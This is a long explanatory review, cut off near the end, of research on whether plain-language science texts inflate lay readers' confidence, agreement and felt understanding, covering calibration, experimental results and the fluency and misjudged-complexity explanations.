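# Do simple explanations inflate lay audiences' confidence and sense of understanding?

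## What it takes for an explanation to inflate confidence

Most people encounter science in simplified form, such as a news article, a patient leaflet, a short video, an answer from an AI system or a plain language summary, which is a short account of a study for laypeople that journals often print beside the scientific abstract. Laypeople are people without specialist training in the subject, however well educated. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) found that laypeople agreed more with easy scientific arguments than with difficult ones, trusted their own judgment of the easy ones more and felt less inclined to ask an expert about them. Researchers now call this pattern the easiness effect. Whether the added confidence is a fault depends on how much the readers also learned, which has to be measured separately.

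A technical explanation of the claim that statins, a common class of drugs, help prevent heart attacks might be "Statins competitively inhibit HMG-CoA reductase; hepatocytes respond by upregulating LDL receptors, which increases clearance of LDL cholesterol from plasma and slows atherogenesis." An explanation in everyday words might be "Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. The liver makes up the shortfall by pulling cholesterol out of the blood, so less collects in the artery walls and fewer arteries get blocked."

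A layperson who reads the technical version can tell that it is about cholesterol and probably not much more. If an editor mistakenly changed "upregulating" to "downregulating", the explanation would stop making sense and most lay readers would not notice. The everyday version lets them notice that sort of mistake. They can also retell the mechanism and use it to work out something new, such as that a blood test some weeks later should show less cholesterol. But neither version lets them judge whether people who take statins really have fewer heart attacks, how many fewer, or which patients benefit. A coherent mechanism can still be wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an equally smooth but wrong explanation, that the sun's enormous gravity should make it easy to get rid of nuclear waste by launching it on rockets and letting it fall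 in. It would be far easier to send the waste out of the solar system.

### What makes an explanation simple

The everyday version of the statin explanation is simple in three ways. It uses familiar words, it omits details such as which kind of cholesterol the liver removes, and it names only one cause of heart attacks, cholesterol, although smoking, blood pressure, age and diabetes also affect the risk.

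An explanation can be simple in one of these ways and not in another. "Hypercholesterolaemia causes myocardial infarction" gives one cause and no detail, but uses difficult words. A long magazine article might cover six causes of heart disease in words that any adult knows. Explanations also vary in how much detail they omit. *Gaining insight through explaining* (2021), a study in which adults read a news story about weather forecasting, uses forecasting to illustrate this. One can say that meteorologists collect data from weather stations and run models on them, or go on to describe the different forecasting tools and the differential equations behind them. Each added piece connects to others at the same depth.

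Naming few causes is the riskiest way to simplify an explanation. A claim can stay true when it is put in plain words or stripped of detail, but leaving out a cause may change what follows from it. Shiffrin and colleagues think belief in a single cause may be the most pervasive illusion of all, among scientists as well as everyone else. They still think such explanations can be useful. For example, they accept that blaming climate change on fossil fuels leaves out most of what happens in the climate, but they consider this explanation useful if it leads people to develop other sources of energy.

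Experiments differ in which kind of simplicity they vary. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, wrote two versions of short texts on climate change, one full of technical terms and abbreviations and one with those terms put into familiar words. They kept the central claim equally easy in both, so their comparison is mostly about wording. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, turned plain language summaries and scientific abstracts of the same four studies into animated videos. The plain versions dropped the jargon and also the pictures of statistical methods, so wording and detail changed together, and a difference between the two kinds of video can't show which of the changes produced it. (The plain versions ran slightly longer, incidentally. Simple does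 not have to mean short.)

### What studies ask their readers

"Confidence" can mean several things. Agreement is how far the reader accepts the claim. Credibility is how far the reader trusts its source, though studies measure this differently. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler asked how credible the author was, while Salzmann and colleagues asked whether the summary itself seemed trustworthy. Judgment confidence is how sure readers are that they can decide whether the claim is true. In the climate experiment, readers rated the statement "I am confident about deciding whether it is correct that [claim]" based on their present knowledge.

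Felt understanding, which is how well people say they understand something, is easy to confuse with judgment confidence. Someone can feel that they understand the statin mechanism perfectly well and still have no idea whether it is true. The weather-forecasting study asked people to rate their own knowledge of the topic from 1 to 7. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025), students read geoscience texts and predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each.

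Studies also measure whether readers want to consult an expert, and the wording of the question matters a good deal. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler separated readers who wanted more information to decide for themselves from readers who wanted to find a competent expert and rely on their judgment. Salzmann and colleagues asked a single question about being able to decide without further information, giving reading the full paper and talking to an expert as examples. Someone who would read the paper but never ask a doctor has no good way to answer that question.

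These outcomes can vary independently. A patient may firmly agree with her doctor about statins because she trusts the doctor, yet say that she could not judge the matter herself.

### Why laypeople depend on experts

That patient's combination of answers is sensible. Modern societies spread knowledge over many specialists, which researchers call the division of cognitive labor, and no one person has the training to check most scientific claims. *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* points out that laypeople often can't observe what a claim is about, such as a gene or a nanoparticle, and need specialized knowledge to fully understand the information about it. To check the statin claim herself, a reader would need to know how the trials assigned patients to treatment, what they counted as a heart attack, how many patients dropped out, and whether any unfavorable trials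 went unpublished. She would also need enough background to see which of these things mattered.

Neither general education nor expertise in another field closes the gap. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that outsiders to epidemiology, including experts on other subjects, can usually get only a big-picture grasp of the science, which is not enough to settle disputes between epidemiologists. The paper adds that people tend to misjudge this because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

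Laypeople can ask what is true or whom to trust, and when they lack the knowledge to answer the first question, the second is often the better one to ask. They still need some vigilance, because an expert may be reporting preliminary results or may have a commercial interest in the answer. But a layperson can find out who funded a trial, or whether several medical bodies give the same advice, without knowing any biochemistry.

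An easy text helps with some of this, since people can't ask sensible questions about a claim they can't follow. But it becomes a problem if readers assume that because they can follow the text, they can also check its claims. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler argue that how easy a text is to read is usually a poor guide to how complicated its topic is. Both statin explanations rest on the same trials, and putting the biochemistry in plain language doesn't make those trials easier to assess.

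### Confidence against accuracy

But if the easy text does teach people something, some of their extra confidence is deserved, and it is useful to ask how much. Researchers call the fit between people's judgment of their performance and their actual performance calibration. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy on the same scale. People are underconfident when their average confidence is lower than their average accuracy.

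Inflation is a comparison between two explanations. An easy explanation inflates confidence, relative to a difficult one, if it raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy:

inflation = (rise in confidence) − (rise in accuracy)

In an invented example, two similar groups of readers take the same test of twenty multiple-choice questions about statins. Those who read a difficult text get 10 right on average (50%) and expect to have got 9 right (45%). Those who read an easy text get 14 right (70%) and expect 15 (75%). Confidence is 30 percentage points higher after the easy text, but accuracy is only 20 points higher, so the easy text inflates confidence by 10 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy moves from 5 points of underconfidence to 5 points of overconfidence.

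The readers of the easy text got four more questions right. Both groups misjudged their own scores by the same amount, but the readers of the easy text overestimated theirs while the other group underestimated theirs. A measure that ignores the direction of the error would miss this change. *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* (Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald, 2026) uses such a measure, 1 minus the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, which comes to 0.95 for both groups here. Inflation can even improve calibration if readers start out badly underconfident.

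Suppose the researchers had asked about confidence but never given the test. They would have seen confidence rise from 45% to 75%, which is compatible with any of the following.

| Accuracy after the difficult text | Accuracy after the easy text | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | from −5 to +25 | 30 points |
| 50% | 70% | from −5 to +5 | 10 points |
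| 50% | 80% | from −5 to −5 | none |
| 50% | 90% | from −5 to −15 | −10 points |

In the last row, the easy text has left readers more confident but also more underconfident than before, because their knowledge grew more than their confidence did.

Experiments have found different combinations of effects on confidence and actual performance. *Gaining insight through explaining* cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which students who watched a fluent video lecture learned as much as those who watched a halting one, but were more confident about how much they had learned. Wiley and colleagues describe an experiment by Serra and Dunlosky in which adding six relevant illustrations to a short text on lightning raised both readers' judgments of their understanding and their test scores, and overconfidence did not increase. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*,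 Smyth (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

Salzmann and colleagues found that plain language videos made viewers feel more able to evaluate a study. But they measured only what their 179 students thought of the videos and of their own abilities, so the experiment cannot show whether the viewers overestimated their ability, or by how much.

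A test can show that confidence is inflated only if it measures accuracy on the same scale as confidence. A 5 on a seven-point agreement scale does not mean a 71% chance of being right. Wiley and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to predict how many questions they would answer correctly. Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald asked participants to identify emotions in recorded voices and divided their confidence ratings, from 0 to 6, by six. This treats "not at all confident" as a 0% chance of being right, although a pure guess among the six emotions would be right about one time in six. The test also has to match the kind of confidence being studied. Questions about how statins work can show whether felt understanding is justified. To find out whether judgment confidence is justified, researchers would have to give readers true and false claims in equally easy prose and see whether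 they could tell them apart. Fictitious claims are poorly suited to such a test, but many of the easiness experiments used them to keep readers' prior knowledge from affecting the results.

### When ratings track quality

People who publish explanations, or build systems that generate them, want to know whether readers' ratings track quality. That could mean that better explanations get higher average ratings, which an editor needs to choose between two summaries. It could mean that readers who rate an explanation higher understood it better, which would help a teacher find the students who are lost. Or it could mean that a reader is more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, which would help her decide what to look up.

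In a hypothetical study, three people read one explanation and three read another. Each takes a ten-question test and rates the explanation they read from 1 to 7. The table gives their scores and two possible sets of ratings, with the readers listed in the same order.

| | Test scores | Ratings, case A | Ratings, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | 8, 7, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Worse explanation | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 6, 5 |

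In case A, the better explanation gets the higher average rating, 6 against 3, so the editor would choose well. The teacher would choose badly, because among readers of either explanation, those who rated it higher understood it less. In case B, the readers who rated an explanation higher understood it better, so the teacher would choose well, but the editor would choose the worse explanation because its average rating is higher.

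In case A, the correlation between ratings and scores across all six readers is about +0.54, which misleadingly suggests that satisfied readers understand more, although the opposite holds within each group. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. Shiffrin and colleagues cite Canadian figures from the 1970s in which French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in the country as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). This happened because most French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller.

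Neither case shows whether readers know which of their own answers are right. Suppose a reader gets eight answers out of ten right, is 75% sure of each of those eight, and is 100% sure of the two she got wrong. Her average confidence is 80%, the same as her score, so she is perfectly calibrated overall even though she is most sure of her wrong answers. Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, describe a student of this kind, who expects 85% and gets 85%, and they distinguish absolute accuracy (the overall fit) from relative accuracy (telling the right answers from the wrong ones). Conversely, a reader who is 90% sure of her eight right answers and 70% sure of her two wrong ones is overconfident by 6 points overall, but she is less sure of the answers she got wrong.

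Readers are rather poor at judging which texts they have understood better. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports an average gamma of about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies. Gamma is the share of text pairs that a reader ranks in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, excluding ties. A gamma of 0.26 means that readers ranked about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

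## Easy texts, agreement and confidence in one's own judgment

Researchers who study the easiness effect show laypeople a claim with an argument for it, vary how easy the argument is to follow, and ask for ratings. They rarely test what their readers know. A group of German psychologists including Lisa Scharrer and Rainer Bromme ran most of the early experiments, and later researchers have largely used the same kinds of rating.

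### The same argument in technical and everyday words

In the two experiments in *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople short arguments for invented medical claims that one thing causes another. The difficult arguments contained many technical terms, which the easy ones replaced with familiar words, as the everyday version of the statin explanation does. The arguments also differed in the kind of support they offered for the claim. Because both versions dealt with the same complicated medical matter, the researchers assumed that laypeople needed an expert just as much after reading either one.

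The easy arguments produced every part of the easiness effect, including the weaker wish to ask an expert. In 2021, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler described the effects of easiness on how readers evaluate claims, in this and similar work, as medium to large. By the usual convention, a medium difference between two averages is about half a standard deviation, and a large one is at least 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average.

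In the group's later experiments, readers separately rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements about deciding based on their current knowledge, deciding after getting more information, and relying on an expert. Many readers agreed with more than one.

The climate experiment shows what the ratings look like. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler asked 43 students, all of whom believed that humans cause climate change, to help an imaginary friend with an essay on the subject. Each student read four texts, easy and difficult, for and against their own view. The averages below are for claims that fitted what the students already believed. (For claims that contradicted their beliefs, easy wording made no significant difference.)

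| Rating from 1 to 7 | Easy text | Difficult text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 |
| Agreement with the claim after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 |
| Confident of deciding on present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 |
| Wants further information in order to decide | 5.02 | 5.63 |
| Wants to find an expert and rely on them | 3.88 | 4.86 |

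The gaps in agreement and confidence are medium (about 0.5 standard deviations), and the gaps in the wish for an expert and in credibility are larger (about 0.7 and 0.8). The standard deviations here measure how much each gap varied from student to student. Students wanted an expert less after the easy text, according to both the averages and the paper's discussion, although the text of the paper reports the opposite in one place.

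The top two rows of the table count slightly against the idea that easy texts win people over. Agreement hardly changed after the easy text, from 5.58 to 5.63, but fell by half a point after the difficult one. Most of the gap seems to come from the difficult text putting readers off. When the students wrote to their friend to justify their verdict, 35% mentioned readability after the difficult text, compared with 14% after the easy one. The students already agreed with the claims, so an easy text had limited room to raise agreement, and the same might not hold for a claim that readers have never heard of.

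The researchers asked about confidence only after each text, so there is no way to tell what caused a gap of one point between the easy and the difficult text. The easy text could have made students surer of themselves, the difficult text could have made them less sure, or both. If plain wording in texts for the public leaves readers about as confident as they were before reading, it is unfair to call it "seductive", though one might still regret that readers lose the warning they get from difficult wording.

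### Articles from the press

When researchers write their own texts, the difficult version may be harder to read than anything a layperson would meet in real life. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper, Stadtler and Bromme used real articles instead. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 73 Germans of varied educational backgrounds, with an average age of 34, and gave each of them a booklet with four scenarios. In each scenario, a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each scenario was followed by an unaltered article on the subject, published between 2007 and 2011. Two of the four articles came from outlets for experts, such as the medical news service Springer Medizin, and two from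 the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The booklets did not include the articles' sources.

Participants believed the claims more after reading either kind of article, and they rated both kinds as credible. But they agreed more with claims from the popular articles and were more confident in their judgment of those claims. They were still not completely sure of themselves, as Fradera notes, but they were less likely to say that they needed an expert. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) reports that participants were also more willing to give the friend a firm recommendation without deferring to expert advice, and that the popular articles were far from extensive.

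So the pattern also appears among people who aren't students, and with the sort of articles people ordinarily read, on questions a friend might ask them, as well as with made-up claims in texts written for an experiment. Agreement went up after both kinds of article, whereas in the climate experiment the difficult text lowered it. The material may explain the difference. The expert articles were digests of research papers that kept some of the technical detail, so they were probably less forbidding than a page full of unexplained terms, and many participants can't have had firm views about chillies.

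The study cannot show that easy reading produced the difference. For example, an expert digest of a hypothetical trial in which ginger slightly reduced muscle pain in thirty volunteers might give the dose, the number of volunteers and the size of the reduction. A tabloid might claim in its headline that ginger beats sore muscles, quote an enthusiastic doctor and leave out the numbers. Readers who agree more with the tabloid could be responding to its short words, but also to the bolder claim, the doctor or the lack of details that might have made them hesitate. A reader who loses confidence on learning that the trial had thirty volunteers is being sensible, and her caution has nothing to do with how hard the text was to read.

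Hiding the name of the outlet only partly removes one such difference, since tabloid prose is easy to recognize. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler also acknowledge that the experiments with real claims did not control for participants' prior beliefs. The experiments with translated terms avoid most of these problems because they change little besides the vocabulary, and they show that wording alone can produce the effect. The experiment with real articles shows that something similar happens when popular science differs from technical writing in all its usual ways at once, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the wording.

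### Are 73 readers enough?

The 2017 study drew a good deal of press attention and some skepticism. A Chemistry World columnist objected that the sample was small and the effect moderate, in a field where many published effects have failed to replicate. He said that, as a layperson, he was reluctant to rely too heavily on the researchers. He also pointed out that all the claims in the study were about health, and wondered whether people would be as confident about the chemistry of photosynthesis as about whether coffee affects the risk of stroke.

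With a sample this small, the effect may be a fluke. Even if it is real, its size is likely to be overestimated, because only a large observed difference reaches statistical significance in a small study and gets noticed. But 73 participants give more precision here than that number suggests, because each person read both kinds of article, which removes differences in people's general confidence from the comparison. A study with two separate groups would need about 146 people in total for the same precision if a person's ratings of the two kinds of article were unrelated, and about 290 if they correlated at 0.5.

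Each booklet held only two popular and two expert articles, which worries methodologists for a different reason. If one of the popular articles happened to be unusually persuasive, the result would mostly reflect that article, and adding more readers would not fix this.

Later studies help with both problems, though they don't all agree. Salzmann and colleagues list experiments that found the effect in climate policy, technology, social psychology and educational research as well as medicine, with students, members of the general public and professionals. Seven of the papers they cite come from Scharrer's own group, but others don't. For example, they describe an experiment by Mohajerzad and colleagues in which practitioners in education felt less dependent on experts after reading an easy research text than after a moderately or fully scientific one. The studies outside medicine also address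 the worry about health claims reasonably well, although nobody seems to have tested texts about tectonic plates.

In a larger study from the United States, Bullock and colleagues (2019) had 650 people read about new technologies with or without jargon, on the theory that jargon makes reading feel difficult as well as making the content harder to understand. The people who read jargon were less willing to believe the science, according to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics*, and those who read the versions without it were more likely to consider themselves knowledgeable. The difference in belief supports the part of the easiness effect that concerns agreement. Considering oneself knowledgeable is closer to felt understanding than to confidence in one's own judgment.

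Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) ran the largest direct test of judgment confidence and could not reproduce the unwelcome effects of avoiding jargon that the theory predicts. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, they gave 1,192 people a text with either more or less jargon and asked how far they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues found that easy wording did not even make the summaries significantly more credible among 1,467 lay readers.

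The criticism of the sample size is therefore still partly justified. Among the experiments described here, easy material raised confidence in judgment in those with 43, 73 and 179 participants, but not in the one with 1,192. The texts may explain the difference, since replacing a few terms in a fairly readable text is a weaker change than replacing dozens in an unreadable one. But it would be odd to keep citing the 2017 result as though larger studies had simply confirmed it.

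### Animated summaries and a video about the effect

Salzmann and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to animated videos, and tried to remove it by telling people about it. They animated four papers in social and political psychology from an earlier experiment by Kerwer and colleagues, in which written plain language summaries had raised credibility and confidence. The papers covered volunteers who helped refugees, an online xenophobic forum, law-breaking politicians and a racial justice protest on a campus. Each video lasted about two minutes, with a narrator reading the original text.

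The analysis included 179 of the 369 people who started the online experiment. Most of the others were excluded because they had not completed the questionnaire or were studying psychology or a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining students to watch either the four plain videos or the four abstract videos. After each video, the students rated how much they agreed with several statements, on a scale from 1 ("I do not agree at all") to 7 ("I totally agree"). The table gives the average ratings across all four videos. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of video had the same effect.

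| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Plain summary | Abstract | Difference in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 | 0.191 |

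The effect on credibility is solid, while the effect on confidence is about half as large and less certain. Salzmann and colleagues tested three outcomes, so the strictest common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the result for confidence does not meet that threshold. The difference in readiness to decide without further information points in the same direction but could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the wording of that question, which mentions talking to an expert, made students cautious.

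The results may be modest partly because the abstracts were not very difficult. Students rated their comprehensibility at 5.13 out of 7. The easy and difficult texts here differed in rated comprehensibility by 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 to 2.7, depending on the topic, in a pilot study for the climate experiment. Much of the difference in the videos also came from one of the four papers, on refugee volunteers, where the plain version scored 5.43 and the abstract 4.40. The gap was half a point or less for each of the other three.

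The plain videos raised students' confidence, but only to an average of 3.52, below the scale's midpoint of 4. The average student therefore still leaned towards disagreeing that they could evaluate the study. If overconfidence is a concern, it is for the students who averaged above the midpoint. Assuming the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, that was somewhat more than a third of the students who saw plain videos and slightly less than a quarter of those who saw abstracts.

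Before seeing any of the summaries, the students had also rated their general ability to judge whether psychological studies are true. Their average rating was 3.90, higher than either group's later confidence about the particular studies. The first question was about ability in general and the second about what a two-minute summary allows, but there is still no sign here that a plain summary left students with a higher opinion of their ability than they started with. They may have recognized that a summary is weak evidence, and the abstracts may have made this more obvious.

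The comparison between two texts in the same experiment is more trustworthy than the exact level of confidence after either one. In the climate experiment, students trusted their own judgment less after the first text than after the second and fourth, whatever those texts were, presumably because they had become used to the task. After an easy text that suited their beliefs, their average was 4.56, which is above the midpoint of the scale. Other claims and other wordings of the question will produce different averages.

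The plain videos also did not make students less curious. Students who had seen plain summaries rated their likelihood of reading comments, watching more on the subject or getting the full paper at 4.18 on average, compared with 4.02 for the others, and the difference was not significant. If easy summaries made people feel that they already knew enough, we would expect the plain videos to have reduced this interest. These are only stated intentions, however, and Salzmann and colleagues suggest that plain summaries may have made the subject more engaging but further reading seem less necessary, so that the two effects canceled out. They also found that students who felt more able to evaluate a study were more inclined to like it, share it or comment on it.

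Before seeing the summaries, 77 of the 179 students watched another animated video, four and a half minutes long, about the easiness effect. It explained the effect, its causes and its possible harms, and suggested ways to counteract it. The students who watched it gave almost the same ratings as those who had not: 4.75 against 4.90 for credibility, 3.26 against 3.33 for confidence and 2.99 against 3.03 for deciding without further information. None of these differences was significant, and the video did not work significantly better for students who then saw plain summaries.

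The researchers based the script on videos that had reduced other biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. Several of those videos ran for half an hour or more and included everyday scenes or prompts to reflect. The students in this study watched at home and may not have paid full attention. Salzmann and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether their video was too weak or the approach itself is wrong.

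The null result also does not rule out that the video had some effect. The ratings varied enough that the data are compatible with a true reduction in confidence of up to about 0.45 points, slightly more than the 0.41-point difference between plain summaries and abstracts. The researchers had planned for a sample that could detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small but useful one. The results show only that a short explanatory video, which would have been an inexpensive remedy, did not produce a large improvement.

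### Ratings without a test

None of these experiments compares participants' ratings with how well they could judge the claims. Press reports went beyond these results. Times Higher Education wrote that easy articles made people overrate their understanding, and the headline of Fradera's article refers to overconfidence, but the 2017 results in that article are ratings of agreement and confidence.

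Scharrer's group calls the added confidence a mistake because plain wording does not give readers the expertise they need to judge a claim. This is plausible for the experiments in which only the vocabulary changed, though it assumes that following a text's reasoning does not help a layperson assess it. The argument is harder to apply to real articles, which differ in content as well as wording.

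Findings on agreement can't replace the missing test of whether easy wording makes readers better or worse at telling accurate claims from false ones. According to Salzmann and colleagues, researchers have found easiness effects with invented claims, accurate ones and false but plausible ones. Greater agreement moves readers closer to the truth when the claim is accurate and further from it when the claim is false. But these results come from different experiments with different readers, so they don't show whether easy wording affects readers' ability to distinguish the two.

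Suppose readers judge ten true claims and ten false ones. With difficult texts, they accept four of each, so they judge ten of the twenty correctly (the four true claims they accept and the six false ones they reject). With easy texts, they might accept seven of each and still judge ten correctly, or they might accept nine true claims and five false ones and judge fourteen correctly. In both cases they accept fourteen claims instead of eight, so a researcher who recorded only agreement could not tell whether accuracy had improved.

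Chemistry World raised the possibility that a little overconfidence might not matter if popular science brings readers closer to the verdict experts would reach. It brings them closer only in the second outcome.

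## Why ease can feel like knowledge, and what weakens the feeling

Psychologists have two main explanations for why easy texts might make laypeople more confident in their own judgment. Effortless reading may produce a feeling that people mistake for knowledge, or people who follow an easy text may conclude that its topic must be simple. A writer who wants to write clearly without giving readers false confidence needs to know which explanation is right. Telling readers that the topic is complicated might be enough if they have mistaken it for a simple one, but it may do little if they are responding to a feeling of ease, because the text will be just as easy to read afterwards.

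### Two explanations of the effect

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read, recognize or think about something. Schwarz (2020) separates factors that affect perception, such as how long a word stays on a screen, from factors that affect how quickly and accurately people understand a message, such as its complexity and coherence.

According to the fluency explanation, a woman who reads the everyday version of the statin text without effort will feel that it is familiar. Information is often easy to process because we already know something similar, as the psychologist Adam Alter says in a conversation published by Edge. Here, the text feels familiar only because somebody chose short words. She still takes the familiarity as a sign that the claim is true and that she knows about statins, as if she had heard it many times. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*,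 likewise describe feelings of knowing and of familiarity as dependent on fluency.

In the misjudged-complexity explanation, the reader notices that she understood the text, infers that the topic is about as simple as the text, and concludes that she can judge the claim without an expert. She would not have reasoned this way from the technical version, because she would not have understood it as well. The Psychologist attributes this explanation to Scharrer's team in its report on the 2017 study with press articles, but then calls the result a "fluency effect", which shows how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. Both can be true, since a feeling of ease may lead the reader to think that the topic is simple. But of the two, only misjudged complexity requires her to hold a mistaken belief about the topic.

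The 2017 paper also suggests, in a passage that Times Higher Education quotes, that simplified accounts may give readers the impression that they already have a fairly complete picture. Someone can know that heart disease is complicated and still assume that the article covered everything important.

A researcher could test whether fluency or misjudged complexity causes the effect by printing the everyday statin explanation in pale gray on white. It would be tiring to read, but the words and the mechanism would stay the same, so readers would have no new reason to think the topic was complicated. They should trust the claim and themselves less than readers of a black-on-white version if fluency causes the effect, but not if misjudged complexity does.

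The researcher could also keep the print the same and add a sentence saying that specialists need years of training to assess the trials. Readers who had thought the topic was simple should then lose their extra confidence, while readers who were relying on the feeling of ease should keep much of it.

The explanations also differ about readers who doubt the claim. Anyone who thinks that a topic is simple should be surer of her verdict whichever way it goes, so an easy text should make a doubter reject the claim more firmly. Fluency should pull her towards accepting it. (Easy wording made no significant difference in the climate experiment when claims contradicted the students' beliefs, which neither explanation predicts without further assumptions.)

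### Evidence that fluency affects judgment

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports an experiment much like the one with gray print. On a white screen, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged statements in the harder colors true about as often as chance would predict, and statements in the easier colors true significantly more often than chance.

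The color of a sentence has no bearing on whether Osorno is in Chile, and it couldn't make the location of a city seem like a simpler topic. So ease can affect judgments of truth without any belief about complexity. The effect of color was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues estimated that repeating a statement increases belief in it by 0.49 standard deviations. The gaps in agreement and confidence in the climate experiment were also about 0.5. A page of unexplained abbreviations is much harder to process than a yellow sentence, so fluency could conceivably produce a gap that large, but the color experiment can't establish that it does.

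Later experiments found similar effects with color contrast and with easy and difficult typefaces. In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer brought together research on many kinds of fluency and treated difficulty as a cue people use to judge whether they have mastered something. If all kinds of ease work alike, we can also learn something about jargon from findings about print colors. But *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) argues that reading a problem easily and having an answer come to mind easily are distinct, and affect later reasoning differently. Following an argument easily may differ from both.

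Fluency effects may also depend on contrast with what came before. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy after several difficult ones. This could help explain why studies of the easiness effect have had mixed results. The students in the climate experiment and the participants in the study with press articles read both easy and difficult texts, and their ratings of the two clearly differed. The students who watched animated summaries saw only one kind, and the effect on their confidence was smaller. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, who could not reproduce the effect on confidence, gave each participant a single text. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways, but it would be worth testing, since people outside the laboratory rarely read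 a technical and a plain account of similar claims one after the other.

Familiarity seems to matter more than repetition itself. Parks and Toth found in 2006 that people's ratings of how familiar a statement felt correlated substantially with how true they thought it was. Ozubko and Fugelsang cite two relevant experiments. In one, by Begg and colleagues, people were more likely to endorse statements on familiar topics. In the other, by Arkes and colleagues, repetition did not make statements more believable in fields that participants said they knew nothing about. That last result makes it harder to explain the easiness effect by fluency, because laypeople reading about an invented medical claim are in much the same position as those participants. However, few of the students who saw the statements about obscure cities can have known much about those cities.

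Judgments of truth are only part of the easiness effect, so the fluency explanation also requires that ease make people think they know more. *Uninformative photos can increase peoples perceived knowledge of complicated processes* (Cardwell, Förster and Garry, 2017) reports a result of this kind. An uninformative photo can't teach anyone how a process works, so the added sense of knowledge must come from something else. Ease is a plausible source, though a photo might also make a process look simpler than it is.

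Undorf (2017) describes experiments in which people listened to words and judged that they had learned the intact ones better than those broken up by gaps, but remembered the broken-up ones better. Serra, in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, accepts that people in laboratories rate their knowledge more highly when material seems easy, even when ease does not predict their test scores. He questions whether this matters much in everyday learning. Teachers seldom hand out texts in hard-to-read colors such as pale yellow, and people who read about a subject for weeks have better evidence of what they know than how easy one page felt. But the objection has less force for someone who reads a single article on statins and then decides whether to take them, since she has little other evidence of how well she understands the subject.

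Fick and colleagues ran the most direct test of this explanation with science texts. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that checks whether one variable could account for the effect of another. Fluency partly or wholly accounted for the link between jargon and the credibility ratings, while metacognitive judgments (people's judgments of their own thinking) did not. Texts with less jargon also made the author seem more honest and better disposed towards readers. These results support fluency as an explanation of why people trust writers they can follow. The support would be stronger if the researchers had assigned the fluency as well as the jargon, because people who trusted the author more may have found the text easier for that reason. The study also did not reproduce the added confidence, so we can't learn from it what causes that confidence when it does occur.

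Readers don't seem to notice ease much. The students in the climate experiment cited readability as a reason for their verdicts far less often after easy texts than after difficult ones, and Scharrer and colleagues found that only 7% did so when an easy text contradicted their beliefs. Ease could therefore affect people without their realizing it. But ease could also have little effect of its own, and jargon could instead be making readers stop and think about how complicated the topic is.

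### When ease is a good sign

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor sign of a good explanation. He traced much of it to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that we could have predicted it. A correct explanation may not produce the feeling, and many wrong explanations have produced it, presumably including the theory of the four humors that doctors relied on when they bled patients with fevers.

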